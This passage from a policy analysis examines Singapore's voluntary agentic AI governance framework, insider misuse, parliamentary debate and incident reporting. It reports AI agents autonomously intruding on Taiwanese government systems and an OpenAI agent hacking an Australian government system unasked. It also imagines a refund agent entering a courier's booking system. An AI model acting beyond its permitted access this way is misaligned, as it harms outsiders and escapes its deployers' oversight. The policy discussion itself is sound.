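The feedback came mostly from organisations that build, sell or use agents. The acknowledgements in Version 1.5 include Google, Microsoft, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, along with the Gradient Institute, whose researchers study multi-agent risks. They do not include OpenAI or Anthropic, although IMDA cites documents from both. Companies that deploy agents know a lot about problems such as wrong bookings and tired reviewers, but they have less experience of how the strongest unreleased models behave in tests.

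### People who deploy agents to do harm

The framework's risk chapters describe attackers as outsiders who trick or compromise somebody else's agent, but attackers can also run their own agents. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) describes a campaign by a group of AI agents against Taiwanese government systems. The Israeli security company Dream disclosed the campaign in August and found that the agents had apparently planned the intrusion, corrected their own errors and adapted with minimal human steering. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, whose monitoring units had noticed the unusual activity in July, confirmed the incident.

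Many criminals still use AI for only part of the work. In the ScopeCreep operation, which CAPSS also describes, Russian-speaking attackers reportedly used AI to help write malicious software disguised as a gaming application. A guide to human checkpoints is irrelevant to such people because they intend to cause harm and won't follow voluntary advice about avoiding it.

Singapore deals with them through other laws and policies. The Online Criminal Harms Act lets the police disrupt scams that use AI, as MDDI (2026) told Parliament on 7 July. In a separate reply on AI and cybersecurity, MDDI advised organisations to replace occasional audits with continuous monitoring and automated detection, rehearse their response to an attack, and use AI to defend themselves. This advice matters even to a company that has no agents. Hostile agents will visit the retailer's website, for example, whether or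 not it uses an agent for refunds.

A guide for deployers can therefore reasonably leave out foreign hackers, but leaving out dishonest employees is harder to defend, because they work for the deployer. Suppose a clerk at the retailer falsely tells the refund agent that 30 of her friends have returned their coffee machines. At S$200 a refund, the retailer loses S$6,000, even though the agent is working properly and nobody has hacked it. In Version 1.5, IMDA makes users responsible for using agents ethically and suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions are unusual, which might expose the clerk. Its OpenClaw advice mentions training to prevent "careless misuse". IMDA does not discuss deliberate misuse by staff as a separate risk, although requiring a warehouse scan before each refund would be a simple remedy.

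The framework also has little on employees who use AI without telling anyone. Senior Minister of State Tan Kiat How gave Parliament an example in October. An employee of Bee Cheng Hiang, a Singapore food company, used an AI-generated script to send emails and exposed the addresses of more than 95,000 customers, according to AsiaOne's *Cannot wait for others to tell us* (2026). The script was not necessarily an agent, but an agent with access to the same mailing list could make the same mistake. The closest risk in the framework is agent sprawl, which IMDA warns about in Version 1.5, but a central register of agents would not include a tool the company did not know about.

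### Support from lawyers, and the objection that guidance lacks force

Law firms have mostly welcomed the framework. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes it as useful for any organisation considering agents. *New Governance Frameworks Offer a Roadmap for Managing Risks*, from the US firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says the framework is more detailed than the World Economic Forum's November 2025 guidance and that companies could put its steps into practice fairly quickly. The article also singles out the Forum's recommendation to filter an agent's inputs and outputs as a further control.

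Davis Wright Tremaine also argues that voluntary guidance can have legal consequences. It says that following such guidance helps a company respond to allegations that its risk management was inadequate, and that certain AI laws protect companies that comply with recognised practices. The firm doesn't say that Singapore's framework qualifies under any of those laws. Its basic point is sound, although law firms earn money by advising on compliance and so have a reason to encourage it. For example, a retailer that had read IMDA's advice on spending limits and ignored it would find it harder to call a S$60,000 loss unforeseeable.

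The main criticism of the framework is that it is voluntary. A careful retailer may follow the guidance to protect its own money, but it has less reason to spend money on preventing harm to others, such as a leak of customers' records or a flood of requests to a courier. The companies that most need to change may also be the least likely to read the guidance.

Members of Parliament have pressed the government on this several times. In October 2025, before the framework existed, Andre Low asked for a specific plan to regulate agents with "unforeseen emergent behaviours" and asked whether it would include new legal powers. MDDI (2025) pointed to existing laws and sector guidelines. In May 2026, the opposition MP Sylvia Lim asked what would prompt the government to turn the framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) did not name a trigger. It replied that safeguards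 are still evolving and that the ministry and sector regulators will keep monitoring how companies use agents.

In the same reply, MDDI wrote that organisations "should not allow high stakes or irreversible actions to take place without human review". IMDA counts payments and outgoing messages among its examples of irreversible actions. Read literally, this would require a clerk to approve each of the refund agent's S$40 payments and every email to a customer. IMDA's own description of the levels of human involvement allows an agent to make small payments alone, so the ministry probably meant something less strict. If the framework became binding, a regulator would have to decide which actions need review.

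In July, MP Alex Yeo asked for the thresholds at which high-risk AI would need regulation. MDDI replied that it considers how people use the technology, what harm it may cause, and whether existing measures work. It gave no numerical threshold and did not say whether it would require human oversight of fully automated decisions. When another MP later asked about tighter requirements, MDDI referred back to the July answer.

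The ministry argues for waiting because guidelines give regulators useful experience before they write rules. In its July reply, it cites draft guidance for banks from MAS and updated guidance for healthcare. It also cites a law against digitally manipulated content about election candidates as evidence that the government will legislate once it finds a gap and a workable remedy. That law dealt with a fairly specific harm, whereas agents can make payments, delete databases or reject job applicants, so one rule for them is much harder to write. A badly chosen rule might require hundreds of approvals that nobody reads properly. But waiting for experience works only if companies report their failures, and the case studies in Version 1.5 contain few error rates.

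### What ministers told Parliament in October 2026

The Australian case brought the issue back to Parliament, where at least three MPs filed questions. An OpenAI agent had hacked a government system in June. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian authorities weeks later, according to AsiaOne.

Josephine Teo said in a written answer on 6 October that no Singapore government agency had received a report of a cyberattack involving an unsupervised AI agent. This is only mildly reassuring, since OpenAI took about two months to notice what its agent had done in Australia. Teo also said the government was continuing to study stronger safeguards for high-risk uses. Elysia Tan reported in the Business Times that Teo wanted a "risk-based and multi-layered approach".

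Tan Kiat How told Parliament the next day that the risks of agents were "extensions of existing challenges", and that the government was still reviewing its rules. His phrase closely matches IMDA's view that the risks are familiar. It describes a leaked customer record well, but it is less apt for an agent that breaks into another country's health database without being asked. Tan also said that the government was running trials to learn how to use agents responsibly, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

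Alex Yam then asked whether AI developers had to notify the local authorities promptly of such incidents. Tan replied that Singapore "certainly welcomes" developers who take responsibility and fix problems quickly, but that it could not "just wait for other people to tell us that they are hacking us". He said organisations, especially those that run critical infrastructure, had to protect themselves, and that the government would keep its incident-reporting rules under review.

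Yam's question points to another omission. In Version 1.5, IMDA advises deployers to set up ways to report an agent's failures and to give users a human contact, but it does not discuss what a deployer should do when its agent has harmed an outsider. Data protection law requires an organisation to report breaches of the personal data it holds, but the victim of an agent's intrusion may not know about it. Suppose the refund agent gets into the courier's booking system and cancels other companies' deliveries. The retailer could find the cause in its own logs, but the courier would see only a fault. IMDA could advise deployers to inform the victim at once, and they could do so without new legislation.
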